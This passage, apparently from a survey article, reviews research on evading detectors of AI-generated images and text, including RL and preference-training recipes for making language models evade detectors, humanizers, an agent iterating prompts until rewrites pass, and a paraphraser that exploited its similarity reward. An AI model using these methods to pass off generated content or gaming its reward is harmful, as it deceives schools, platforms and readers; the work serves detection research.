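This comes to about 1,000 queries per image. The later steps smooth out the changes, so the final image has no visible layer of noise.

TIGA evaded all four target detectors 100% of the time, which is only slightly better than two existing query attacks on finished images, which averaged over 99.6%. However, TIGA's images had fewer visible flaws, and more of them evaded detectors that were not used in the attack. The table below compares TIGA with two of the existing attacks, and its ranges cover the four choices of target detector.

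| Unseen detector | Unaltered images that pass | R²BA | BruSLe | TIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 21% | 18–22% | 31–34% | 47–68% |
| Effort | 22% | 11–36% | 54–60% | 67–86% |
| PGC | 4% | 9–13% | 0.4% | 22–49% |

TIGA evaded two other unseen detectors almost every time, but this shows little because both already accepted most unaltered synthetic images as real. The detector that used the design of Wang and colleagues accepted 78% of them, and DIRE accepted 91%. All five detectors had been trained on pictures of objects, whereas the test images were faces.

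The set-up also helped the attack because the substitutes had trained on the same kind of images as the target, from the same diffusion model. Shared training data is one of the properties that raised transfer in Mamede and colleagues' experiment. TIGA also has more freedom than attacks on a finished image because it can change a person's hair colour or skin tone. Such changes are a problem for someone who needs to disguise a particular picture, but not for someone who needs any convincing face for a fake account.

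### Attacks on reconstruction-based detectors

AEROBLADE has no classifier to attack, which might seem to protect it. But an attacker who knows that the detector measures reconstruction error can simply increase that error. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, searched for a small change η that maximises

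LPIPS(x + η, D(E(x + η)))

The attacker needs only the encoder and decoder of the model that made the image, and doesn't have to query or otherwise access the detector. For open models, the encoder and decoder are public. A defender would want to use the same pair because it gives the lowest error for that model's images.

An attack on AEROBLADE and two refinements, HFI and RDD, was tested on 300 synthetic images and 100 real ones. Changing pixel values by 3 or 4 levels out of 255 was generally enough to reduce AUROC to 0.5 or less. The attack also worked when the detector used a different encoder and decoder from the attacker's. RDD resisted the attack best. It compares an image's reconstruction error with that of a rotated copy, which cancels some of the differences unrelated to the image's origin. The sample was small, and an attacker who uses a proprietary generator may not have its encoder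 and decoder.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked the detectors AEROBLADE, DIRE and LaRE² with 10,000 images for each of four generators. With full access and changes of up to 8 levels, the attack reduced accuracy from high to nearly 0%. One reason is that the reconstruction error is so small. For DIRE, the attack changed the measured error by about 90% of its size.

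Jiang and colleagues then attacked detectors whose method and training generator both differed from those of the substitute. Average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%. They had altered both real and synthetic images, and the target usually put all of them in the same class, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test. Fakes pass when that class is "real", but a detector that labels every image "synthetic" still catches them all, although it is useless because it also flags the altered photographs. Average accuracy therefore does not measure how often the attack would pass off fakes as real.

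### Which attacks survive compression and resizing

Social media platforms usually compress and resize uploaded images. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, so either can erase an attacker's changes as well as the traces a detector relies on.

Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*. They made adversarial examples using one detector, UnivFD, and tested them on another, RINE, which they had not queried while making them. Their own attack, DuFIA, targets middle-layer features that different detectors are likely to share. The table gives RINE's accuracy on one set of GAN images; lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

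| Attack | No compression | Quality 90 | Quality 60 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 98.7% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 48.5% | 73.6% | 74.9% | 80.3% |
| DuFIA | 23.5% | 30.1% | 44.5% | 55.1% |

Compression undid most of the damage from projected gradient descent but only part of that from DuFIA. Other attacks on finished images are more fragile. In Du and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50 detector, compression at quality 50 cut the success rate of SimBA, which tries out small changes by querying the target, from 78.6% to 1.3%. Halving the image size cut BruSLe's success rate from 99.1% to 22.3%.

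TIGA lost little, with 92.4% of its images still passing at quality 50 and 91.7% at half size. At quality 10, 97.3% passed, but so did 86% of SimBA's images, which almost never passed at quality 50. Such heavy compression therefore seems to defeat the detector by itself.

An attacker can also design changes to survive later image processing. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* by randomly resizing or otherwise transforming the image at every step of the search. They developed the changes using several substitute detectors and never queried the targets. Average AUROC over four detectors fell from 87.5% to about 0%, so the detectors ranked almost every fake as more authentic than the real images.

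Mavali and colleagues then simulated a badly degraded upload by blurring the images, halving their size, compressing them at quality 20 and adding noise. This lowered AUROC to 66.6% on images without an attack, and the strongest attack lowered it further, to 28.2%. They also lowered the AUROC of a commercial detector from 98.9% to 76.6%, and its operators confirmed the finding. They did not upload images to real platforms, whose processing can differ and change over time.

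The attack on reconstruction error also survives moderate processing. Demchenko and colleagues found that light compression, at quality 90, restored a little of the detectors' performance, but stronger compression hurt the detectors more than the attack. Zhao and Stamm did not test whether their trained generator's attack survives compression or resizing. They saved the altered images as PNG files, which preserve every pixel exactly. Since the generator changed a typical pixel by only about 2 levels, its success rates may not hold for images shared online.

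## Evading detectors of machine-written text

Words cannot change smoothly as pixels can, so a text generator has to learn from a detector without using its gradient, usually by treating the detector's score as a reward.

### Why the gradient stops at the words

At each position, a language model computes a probability for every token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it gives "big" a probability of 0.60 and "large" 0.40, and draws "big". If training changes these to 0.59 and 0.41, the draw will usually still produce "big" and the detector's score will stay the same. Occasionally it will produce "large" instead, and the score will jump. There is no word between "big" and "large" that would let the score change gradually, so the detector's gradient cannot pass through the draw to the generator's weights.

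MalGAN avoided a similar obstacle by training on fractional values instead of rounded ones. An attacker could likewise feed a detector weighted mixtures of words, but commercial detectors accept only finished text. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) cite two early text GANs whose samples people found more realistic than those of ordinarily trained models, but note that most work on text avoids GAN training because of the sampling step.

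### The detector's score as a reward

The way round the problem is to consider the average score over many texts. Suppose a detector gives the sentence with "big" a 0.2 probability of being human-written and the one with "large" 0.7. With the original probabilities, the average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.400. With the new ones it is 0.405. The average changes smoothly even though each sentence keeps its score. In general,

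∇θ E[r(y)] = E[r(y) · ∇θ log πθ(y)]

Here πθ(y) is the probability that a model with weights θ writes the text y, and r(y) is the reward, such as the detector's estimate of how likely it is that a person wrote y. The attacker can compute the gradient on the right-hand side from their own model and needs only the number r(y) from the detector. Reinforcement learning uses this relation, so query access to a detector that returns a score is enough for the attack.

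A model that pursues the reward alone may drift into nonsense that happens to score well. Training therefore usually maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(πθ, πref)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's output probabilities match those of the original model, πref, and grows as they move apart. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. This protects fluency and, indirectly, meaning, but the term does not compare the meaning of any two texts.

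Nicks and colleagues pursued the same goal with preference training, after using the scores directly as rewards had worked much worse. Their generator, the open language model Llama-2 7B, wrote two texts for each prompt, and the detector's scores decided which was the "winner" w and which the "loser" l. Training then minimised

L = −log σ( β · [ log(πθ(w)/πref(w)) − log(πθ(l)/πref(l)) ] )

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss drops to 0.41.

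Nicks and colleagues compare this to a single round of generator training in a GAN, because the detector stays fixed. RADAR, a 2023 system, trains a paraphraser and a detector together.

### What evasion costs in quality

The next table shows the results against a detector that OpenAI built on RoBERTa, an older language model. Perplexity measures how badly the generator predicts human-written web text, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the tuned model's text more fluent than the original model's.

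| β | AUROC | Perplexity | Preferred for fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.84 | 8.7 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 8.9 | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 9.0 | 52.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 11.7 | 41.1% |

A moderate drop in detection barely reduced text quality by these measures, although human judges slightly preferred the original model. With β at 0.05 and GPTZero, a commercial detector, as the target, AUROC fell to 0.06 and the text became incoherent. One sample moved from neuroimaging evidence to British battalions in Singapore.

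An AUROC of 0.06 shows that the model had exploited the detector rather than imitated people. Reversing the detector's scores would raise the AUROC to 0.94, so human and machine-written text remain easy to tell apart.

Training with about 10,000 queries, far fewer than MalGAN used, had a substantial effect on the RoBERTa detector. That many queries to a commercial detector typically cost less than $150. The model trained against the RoBERTa detector lowered the AUROC of Originality.ai, a commercial detector that uses a similar network, from 0.99 to 0.69, but barely affected two of the other three commercial detectors. In general, training against the detectors that were hardest to evade transferred best to other detectors.

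In a test modelled on a creative-writing class, Nicks and colleagues trained a small chat model for two hours to evade Originality.ai. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate fell from 89% to 32%, then to 23% after a second round of training.

### Rewriting a finished text

A paraphraser starts from an existing text, so its reward also has to protect the meaning. Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a small language model to rewrite texts with a reward that, apart from some rescaling, was

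R(x, y) = 1 − p(y) + 0.1 · s(x, y)

Here p(y) is a weighted average of two detectors' estimates of the probability that the rewrite y is machine-written, and s(x, y) is the similarity between numerical representations of the original x and the rewrite. The model wrote eight rewrites of each original. Training made the rewrites with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

They tested the result on more than 14,000 machine-written texts, with each detector's threshold set to give a false-positive rate of 1%. The table gives detection rates.

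| Detector | Used in training? | Original | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Average | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

Three of the four detectors were weak to begin with, and paraphrasing without detector feedback accounted for part of the drop. The drop on MAGE is the most informative result, because MAGE caught most of the original texts and was not used in training.

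The rewrites were much worse than plain paraphrases. A language model acting as judge gave them 2.5 out of 5 for quality and 2.6 for preserving the meaning, while plain paraphrases scored 3.8 and 4.1. Another model estimated how well the original and the rewrite implied each other, and gave an average of 0.32, compared with 0.97 for plain paraphrases. The similarity measure used in the reward still averaged 0.90 even though the rewrites lost much of the meaning, so the paraphraser had learned to exploit weaknesses in that measure as well as in the detectors.

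Attackers can also take the reward from commercial detectors. *AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) reports success rates of at least 92% for paraphrasers tested on the detectors they had trained against. But when Ranganath and Ramesh tested a version trained against one open detector, the MAGE detector still identified 65% of its output. An attacker without access to the target detector can take the reward from a substitute, as *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) did in a contest where entrants could not access the official detectors.

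Some attacks need no training against a detector. Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, reduced the detection rate of Pangram, a leading commercial detector, from 77% to 24% while largely preserving the text's quality.

### Humanizers

Few users who want to disguise machine-written text train a model themselves. Companies sell tools, known as humanizers, that rewrite generated text and are meant to make it pass as human. Turnitin, whose software many schools use to check student work, added a feature in 2025 to recognise such rewrites, according to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025). Humanizers usually rely on a language model, so a well-trained detector can often recognise their output.

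Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured how much difference a humanizer makes to detection in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write counterparts of similar length. They ran every generated passage through one commercial humanizer at its default setting. The ranges below cover all combinations of genre and language model.

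| Detector | Human texts flagged | Generated texts missed | Missed after the humanizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa (open) | 31–78% | 1–51% | 15–95% |

Rewriting had little effect on Pangram and made Originality.ai somewhat less effective on short texts, while GPTZero missed about half the rewritten passages or more in most categories. The open detector was unusable even before the rewriting. Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds for the first two columns of results using the same passages they tested on, which makes every detector look somewhat better than it would on new text.

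They did not measure how the humanizer affected the writing, but their samples show that it could change the facts. In a generated report on a failed bill in North Dakota, it added a witness and, in the last lines, attributed the outcome to a court defeat that the original had not mentioned.

Pangram's result shows resistance to one widely available tool. A detector's developer can obtain such a tool and train on its output, but an attacker who keeps adjusting the rewriting to a particular detector is harder to defend against. Simply asking a language model to imitate a particular author can also cause errors. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The detectors caught at least 99% of the text written from basic prompts, but missed 10% (Pangram), 11% (GPTZero) and 18% (Originality.ai) of the imitations. Scientific writing was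 the hardest genre, where they missed 24% to 29% of the imitations.

### Adapting a detector to unlabelled text

When a new way of disguising machine-written text appears, the developer of a fixed detector has to collect examples, label them and retrain the detector. By then, many users may already have adopted the new method. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) proposes shortening this delay with test-time adaptation, in which a detector continues to learn from the unlabelled texts that users submit.

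Their main method needs a collection of known human texts and a batch of unlabelled submissions. It looks for a classifier that accepts all the known human texts and as few of the submissions as possible. Human submissions resemble the known human texts, so the classifier has to accept them too. If generated texts differ consistently from human ones, the classifier can learn to reject them without any labelled examples of generated text.

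The method alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate how much of the batch is human. Suppose 40% of the known human texts score above some high threshold, but only 10% of the submissions do. If no generated text scores that high, the human share of the batch is 10/40, or 25%.
2. Set aside the 25% of submissions that look most human, label the rest as generated for the time being, and retrain the classifier on them and the known human texts. Then return to step 1 with the new scores.

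Some of the temporary labels will be wrong, but they can improve from one round to the next. The approach depends on generated texts having something in common. Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked students to admit to forbidden use of AI and noticed that an unusual number of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize". Many replies with the same phrase suggest a shared source, even though a single one proves nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues had made a related argument about several texts from one account, whereas here the texts can come from many users.

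In the main experiment, a language model rewrote abstracts of scientific papers, and an AI agent repeatedly revised the model's instructions until the rewrites evaded a given detector. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% on ordinary rewrites to 27.0% on disguised ones, counting a verdict of "AI-assisted" as half a detection. The adapted detector caught 93.3% of disguised rewrites.

Zewe's MIT News article on this work first calls the second figure "93 percent accuracy" but later describes it as the share of disguised text caught. The paper confirms the later description, so both figures are detection rates. In that test, which used equal numbers of human and generated texts, Pangram's accuracy was 63.5%.

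The comparison is still uneven. Pangram classified whole abstracts, because its makers do not consider it reliable on single sentences, while the new detectors classified one sentence at a time, which is harder. But the new detectors had trained on human abstracts from the same source and on unlabelled examples of the disguise they had to catch. Pangram is a general-purpose product and had neither advantage. Scientific writing was also its weakest genre in Epoch AI's test.

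A fairer comparison used two detectors with the same underlying network over three rounds of attack. One was retrained on labelled examples of all earlier disguises, and the other was adapted using unlabelled text that included the latest disguise. In the last round, the retrained detector caught 49.2% of the disguised sentences and the adapted one caught 99%. Their overall accuracies were 69.3% and 94.4%. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on human and generated text, so both must have flagged about one human sentence in ten. By the same calculation, Pangram had flagged practically no human abstracts. Despite its much higher detection rate, the adapted detector would produce too many false positives for many settings, though combining the results for several sentences could reduce them.

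The agent could also defeat the adapted detector as long as the detector's batch of submissions stayed the same. The detector recovered only after the batch included examples of the new disguise, so the first users of a disguise may go undetected. Attackers might also submit misleading texts to corrupt the training, a risk that Ren and colleagues mention but did not test. If language models come to write just as people do, the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues derived for AUROC applies to adapted detectors as well.

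Detectors can also miss text from new language models when nobody is trying to evade them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram recognised only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts in Ren and colleagues' test as generated or AI-assisted. An update in May raised that share considerably. Pangram had reported a detection rate of 99.5% for the model, but it may have used longer texts or different prompts.

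### False accusations and the threshold

In Ranganath and Ramesh's experiment, lowering the threshold for flagging a text would have caught few additional disguised texts. Raising the permitted false-positive rate from 1% to 5% raised the average detection rate for the rewritten texts only from 2.4% to 7.6%. Given 10,000 honest essays and 1,000 disguised ones, a school that made this change would catch 52 more disguised essays and wrongly flag 400 more honest ones.

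A strict limit on false accusations can also make undisguised machine-written text hard to catch. Jabarian and Imas set such limits and adjusted each detector's threshold to meet them. The table shows how much of Claude Opus 4's text the detectors then missed when no humanizer had altered it.

| Highest permitted false-positive rate | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
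| 5% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 96.8% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 2.9% | 99.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 23.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 51.3% | 100% | 100% |

GPTZero failed suddenly because its false-positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold tested from 0.1 to 0.9, with about 14 of the 1,992 human passages scoring at least 0.9. The only way to get below that rate was to flag nothing. The last row is less precise than it looks, since 0.01% of 1,992 passages is less than one passage.

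Schools have reason to insist on low false-positive rates. Vanderbilt University switched off its detector in 2023 after concluding that even a rate of 1% would produce too many wrong accusations, according to Nicks and colleagues. The same year, Turnitin acknowledged a false-positive rate of 4% for single sentences, ABA Journal reported in *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. If such errors were independent, a human-written essay of 25 sentences would have a 64% chance of containing at least one flagged sentence. Turnitin says that its scores should not be the only basis for action against a student, and it told NPR that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing (Michigan Public, 2025).

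A detector set up this way can look excellent in a test that contains only human writing. Pangram and Originality.ai did so in a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, but The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* points out that this result gives little information about how much AI text they miss.

Even a detector with a well-chosen threshold may wrongly flag more human text as human writing changes. To simulate this, Ren and colleagues trained a conventional detector on human abstracts from 2010 and machine-written counterparts, then tested it on later human abstracts. The share of human sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 14% in 2010 to 27% in 2020, before AI writing was common. With test-time adaptation, the rate stayed at about 10% in one version and rose from 9% to 14% in another. The version with the stable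 rate was worse at catching generated text. Developers who want to retrain on current human writing now have trouble finding text that is certainly human. They can pay people to write it, but that text may differ from what the detector will have to judge.

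## What happens when both sides keep retraining

Most of the experiments so far end with the attacker's first success. In practice, a defender can collect the inputs that got through and retrain the detector on them, and the attacker can then train against the new version. Hu and Tan repeated this exchange ten times with MalGAN.

### MalGAN's ten rounds

The target was a random forest, which missed almost all of the generator's output. Hu and Tan retrained the forest on that output, and it then caught 100% of the adversarial examples, including those made from malware in the test set. They then resumed training the generator against the new forest, and detection fell to 0% within one pass through the training data. The same thing happened in all ten rounds. Hu and Tan concluded that malware detectors based on machine learning can hardly work under these conditions.

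However, the conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Hu and Tan assume that malware authors can get a copy of each updated detector as soon as the company releases it. They can then query that copy freely without anyone else seeing. If the detector ran on the company's own servers, one pass through the larger training set would send it about 108,000 queries. The attacker also knew all 160 features, which never changed between rounds, and the defender always retrained with another random forest. A monotone detector would have stopped this generator, which can only add features.

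The missing false-positive rates matter here too, since a detector that flags every program also catches 100% of adversarial examples. Hu and Tan also do not say whether the forest kept training on examples from earlier rounds. If it saw only the latest batch, the generator may have returned to an evasion method that worked in an earlier round.

### A contest with tighter limits on the attacker

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) describes a similar contest in which the defender gained ground. The defender is a censor whose classifier uses the size, direction and timing of a connection's first 30 packets to guess which application sent them. The attacker wants blocked traffic to pass for traffic from one particular allowed application, and trains a neural network to pad or delay packets within fixed limits. The network learns from substitute classifiers and never queries the censor's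 own.

Both sides trained from scratch in each round. The censor used its original data plus an equal amount of newly altered traffic, correctly labelled. The attacker's success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after the first update, then to 52.4%, 46.8% and 43.5%. Each drop was a little over half the previous one. If that pattern continued, the rate would level off near 40%, though four rounds are too few to establish it. The success rates of two older attacks fell from about 60% to about 17%.

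The limits on the attacker probably explain much of the difference from MalGAN. MalGAN's generator could add any number of features and learned from the target detector's classifications, while this generator could only lengthen or delay packets and had to cause misclassification into one specific class.

Some flaws in the experiment favour the censor and others favour the attacker. The censor trained on altered versions of the same connections later used to test it, which probably made it look better. But it kept only the latest round's examples, so older evasions could work again. The attacker also saw all 30 packets before altering the first, which is impossible on a live connection. When it could not see later packets in advance, it succeeded only 33.2% of the time on the same dataset, even against classifiers that had not retrained.

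Having the classifier examine more packets helped the censor more than retraining it did. When Wu and colleagues increased the number from 30 to 50, the evasion rate fell to 43.6%, about the same as after four rounds of retraining. With 100 packets it fell to 26.1%, and the classifier remained accurate on ordinary traffic. The attacker still altered only the first 30 packets in these tests, so an attacker that altered more might evade detection more often.

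### Why alternating training can cycle

A game with two numbers shows how both sides can keep improving their replies without getting anywhere. Let x be the distance of one feature of the attacker's inputs from the harmless average, and y the weight that a linear detector gives this feature. The attacker wants a low score and the detector a high one:

min over x, max over y:  V(x, y) = xy

The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the attacker's inputs look average and the detector ignores the feature. Suppose both sides take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time:

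x ← x − 0.1·y

y ← y + 0.1·x

Suppose the attacker starts at x = 1 and the detector's weight y starts at 0. The detector raises y because the attacker's inputs have high values, and the attacker lowers x in response. After about 16 steps x passes zero, but y is still large, so x keeps falling. The detector then lowers y until it becomes negative, and the attacker responds by raising x. A full circuit takes about 63 steps.

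The circuits also grow. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01·(x² + y²)

so each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, and 100 steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. If the two sides take turns instead, each replying to the other's latest value, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely without getting closer.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in a tiny GAN whose real data are all the number 0. The generator outputs a single number, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a single weight. With one choice of loss, this is the game above. With the original GAN loss, the spiral is slower. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it grows by a factor of about 1.13 in 100 steps of size 0.1, and smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it.

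Damping can turn the spiral inward. If every step in the example also shrinks the detector's weight by 2%, the distance after 100 steps is about 0.6 of its starting value. Mescheder and colleagues prove that similar penalties on the discriminator's slope make GAN training converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. Their counterexample doesn't apply to every GAN. Earlier work had proved convergence near the equilibrium for data spread over the whole space of possible inputs, but photographs probably fill only a thin slice of that space.

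Companies usually retrain a detector fully instead of updating it by one small gradient step, and the attacker then looks for the best reply. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this cycle of full retraining and best reply can also go on forever, even with a linear classifier.

Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in malicious inputs and −0.1 in harmless ones, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.3. The detector starts with a positive weight, so the attacker lowers the malicious average to −0.2. That is now below the harmless average, and the retrained detector switches to a negative weight. The attacker then raises the original average to 0.4, and the next detector switches back. (In the theorem the attacker alters both classes, but altering one is enough here.)

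Balcan and colleagues show that their game still has an equilibrium in which the classifier gives no weight to features that the attacker can push across the boundary in this way. Retraining on the latest attack may never reach that equilibrium, but training directly against the attacker's best reply does.

A detector that ignores the features an attacker can change may perform worse on ordinary traffic. When Wu and colleagues removed packet sizes and timing, leaving only packet directions, which their attacker could not change, evasion dropped to 2.74%. But the classifier's F1 score on ordinary traffic, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms, fell from 97.2% to 41.5%.

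MalGAN's swings between 0% and 100% look like such a cycle, but Hu and Tan did not test old adversarial examples on later detectors, so the generator may instead have found a new way to evade detection each time.

A defender can guard against old evasions by continuing to train on them. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) did this with simulated accounts modelled on state-run Twitter campaigns. Both the accounts and the detectors sometimes trained against their opponents' earlier behaviour.

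Even so, a detector trained against only one kind of account did badly against others. One scored an F1 of 0.75 against the kind it was trained on, but 0.31 against accounts first trained to evade a different detector. Guessing would score about 0.5. Training one detector on all ten groups of accounts raised the score against those unfamiliar accounts from 0.31 to 0.78. This detector missed 15% of adaptive accounts and had a false-alarm rate of 10%, compared with 43% and 12% for a detector trained only on archived campaigns. A new attack on the finished detector raised its miss rate to between 18% and 23%.

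### When no fixed detector is stable

Balcan and colleagues' attacker always makes the largest useful change, whether or not it affects the verdict. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters* that no pair of fixed strategies is stable when the attacker is penalised for making changes.

Repeated retraining can lead the attacker and the detector into a cycle. For example, the detector may flag a strip of inputs just inside its boundary, some malicious and some harmless. The attacker moves the malicious ones across the boundary. Only harmless inputs remain in the strip, so the best detector for the new data stops flagging it. Malicious inputs in the strip then pass without any change, so the attacker stops moving them. The detector has to flag the strip again, and the cycle repeats.

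Pinot and colleagues also prove that for any fixed classifier in their setting, some random mixture of classifiers does better against the strongest attack. Randomising helps because the attacker doesn't know which classifier it will face.

Suppose a defender has two detectors, A and B. An evasion always beats the detector it was made for and beats the other with probability t. The table shows the share of attacks caught.

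| | Attack made for A | Attack made for B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender uses A | 0 | 1 − t |
| Defender uses B | 1 − t | 0 |

An attacker who moves last sees which detector is in use and always gets through. A defender who moves last sees the attack, picks the other detector and catches a fraction 1 − t of attacks. If the defender chooses between A and B at random with equal probability, either attack succeeds with probability ½ + t/2. The defender therefore catches (1 − t)/2 of attacks, even if the attacker knows both detectors and the odds. With t = 0.2, the defender catches 0%, 80% and 40% of attacks in the three cases.

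An attacker can also choose at random, which prevents the defender from catching more than (1 − t)/2 on average. This is an instance of John von Neumann's theorem that when two players have finitely many options and one's gain is the other's loss, the order of moves doesn't matter if both can randomise. *Games of GANs* (Mohebbi Moghadam, Boroomand and colleagues, 2021) describes the theorem as the central result for such games. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends it to classifiers and attacks with infinitely many options, where approximate equilibria exist.

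The benefit of choosing a detector at random depends on the transfer rate t. The deepfake detectors that Mamede and colleagues tested had average transfer rates of 7.2% and 19.5% for two attacks. At those rates, a random choice between two equally likely detectors would catch 46% or 40% of evasive fakes, but at t = 0.8 it would catch only 10%. Adding detectors raises the share, to 64% with five equally likely ones and t = 0.2. But an attacker can train one evasion against all the detectors at once, as Zhao and Stamm did with their generator, and the assumption about transfer then fails.

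Randomising is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If the defender picks a detector at random for every submission, an attacker with t = 0.2 needs fewer than two tries on average to get the same file through. The defender can prevent this by making a secret choice for each file and keeping it fixed. Randomising adds few false alarms, because the overall false-positive rate is the average of the two detectors' rates.

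### Who gets to move last

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether the attacker or the defender effectively moves last depends on how often each side updates. A deployed detector normally stays fixed while attackers study it, so spammers can tailor their messages to a filter that stays in place for months. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, most of the messages will meet a filter that has already adjusted to them. Spammers then have to plan for the next filter, and the defender effectively moves last. This requires a large gap between the two speeds and reliable data on the new messages within hours.

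Turnitin's updates are much slower. According to the release notes for its *AI writing detection model*, Turnitin added detection of "word spinners", which paraphrase generated text, in December 2023, and of the newer humanizers, or "bypassers", on 27 August 2025. By then, humanizers had been spreading for two years, according to a Turnitin press release (2025). Updates meant to catch more AI writing followed seven weeks later, on 14 October 2025, and four months after that, on 12 February 2026. Turnitin says both kept false positives low but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much either update helped.

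These updates do not change old reports, so an essay that passed in September keeps its result unless someone submits it again. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) notes that a draft submitted before an update and a final version submitted after it may get different scores. Someone who has checked a disguised draft therefore cannot be sure that the final version will pass, and honest students face the same uncertainty.

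Updates can also introduce errors. In December 2023, Turnitin released an update that accidentally let its detector score texts of fewer than 300 words, on which it is less accurate. The company fixed this nine days later.

### What each round costs

Labels are usually a bigger problem for the defender than for the attacker. Attackers know which of their inputs are malicious and can get any other labels they need from the detector's verdicts. The defender has to find the new evasions among inputs that the detector passed, then label enough of them to retrain. Hu and Tan expect this to take long enough for the malware to spread. In both their experiment and Wu and colleagues', the defender received a full set of correctly labelled examples after each round, so this delay did not arise.

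The amount of computing an attacker needs can fall or rise over repeated rounds. MalGAN's first training took about 40 passes through the data, and each later round took only one. McFadden and colleagues had to increase the attacker's training over 15 rounds in which the malware detector kept all the adversarial examples it had collected. Even though they trained a new attacker with full access each time, the same amount of training produced fewer and fewer evasions.

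Evasion can also make an attack less useful. In Tian and Rizoiu's simulation, the accounts that evaded detection best posted more slowly and retweeted less, much like ordinary users. But people who run influence campaigns want an audience. When Tian and Rizoiu also rewarded accounts for predicted reactions to their posts, the gain in evasion shrank by 12 percentage points in two of the three groups and by 3 in the third. Accounts rewarded only for predicted reactions tended to become easier to catch, because rapid, emotional retweeting was typical of the campaigns that Twitter had already removed.

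False alarms harm both the defender and its honest users. Wu and colleagues warn that a censor who tightens the boundary around disguised traffic risks blocking the allowed applications that the traffic imitates. Their round-by-round results cover only evasion, so they do not show how much allowed traffic would be blocked. Turnitin has sometimes accepted missed detections to avoid false accusations. Since July 2024, its reports have shown an asterisk in place of scores from 1% to 19%.

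### Limiting and watching queries

An attacker's nearest equivalent to a false alarm is a query that the detector flags, because it can lead to a blocked account or a human review. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure an attack's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that the detector flags. Each query costs c₀, and each flagged query costs an additional c_flagged, which may be far larger. The researchers measured Q_total and Q_flagged for attacks that see only verdicts. They attacked an ordinary image classifier and counted a query as flagged when the classifier assigned it the image's original class.

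| Attack | Queries per image (median) | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| Boundary | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |

RayS's count is not strictly comparable with the others because RayS limits the change to any single pixel, while the others limit the total change. If a website closed an account after ten flagged uploads, an attacker would use up 25 accounts to disguise one image, even with RayS. Attackers can buy more accounts, but this makes each image much more expensive.

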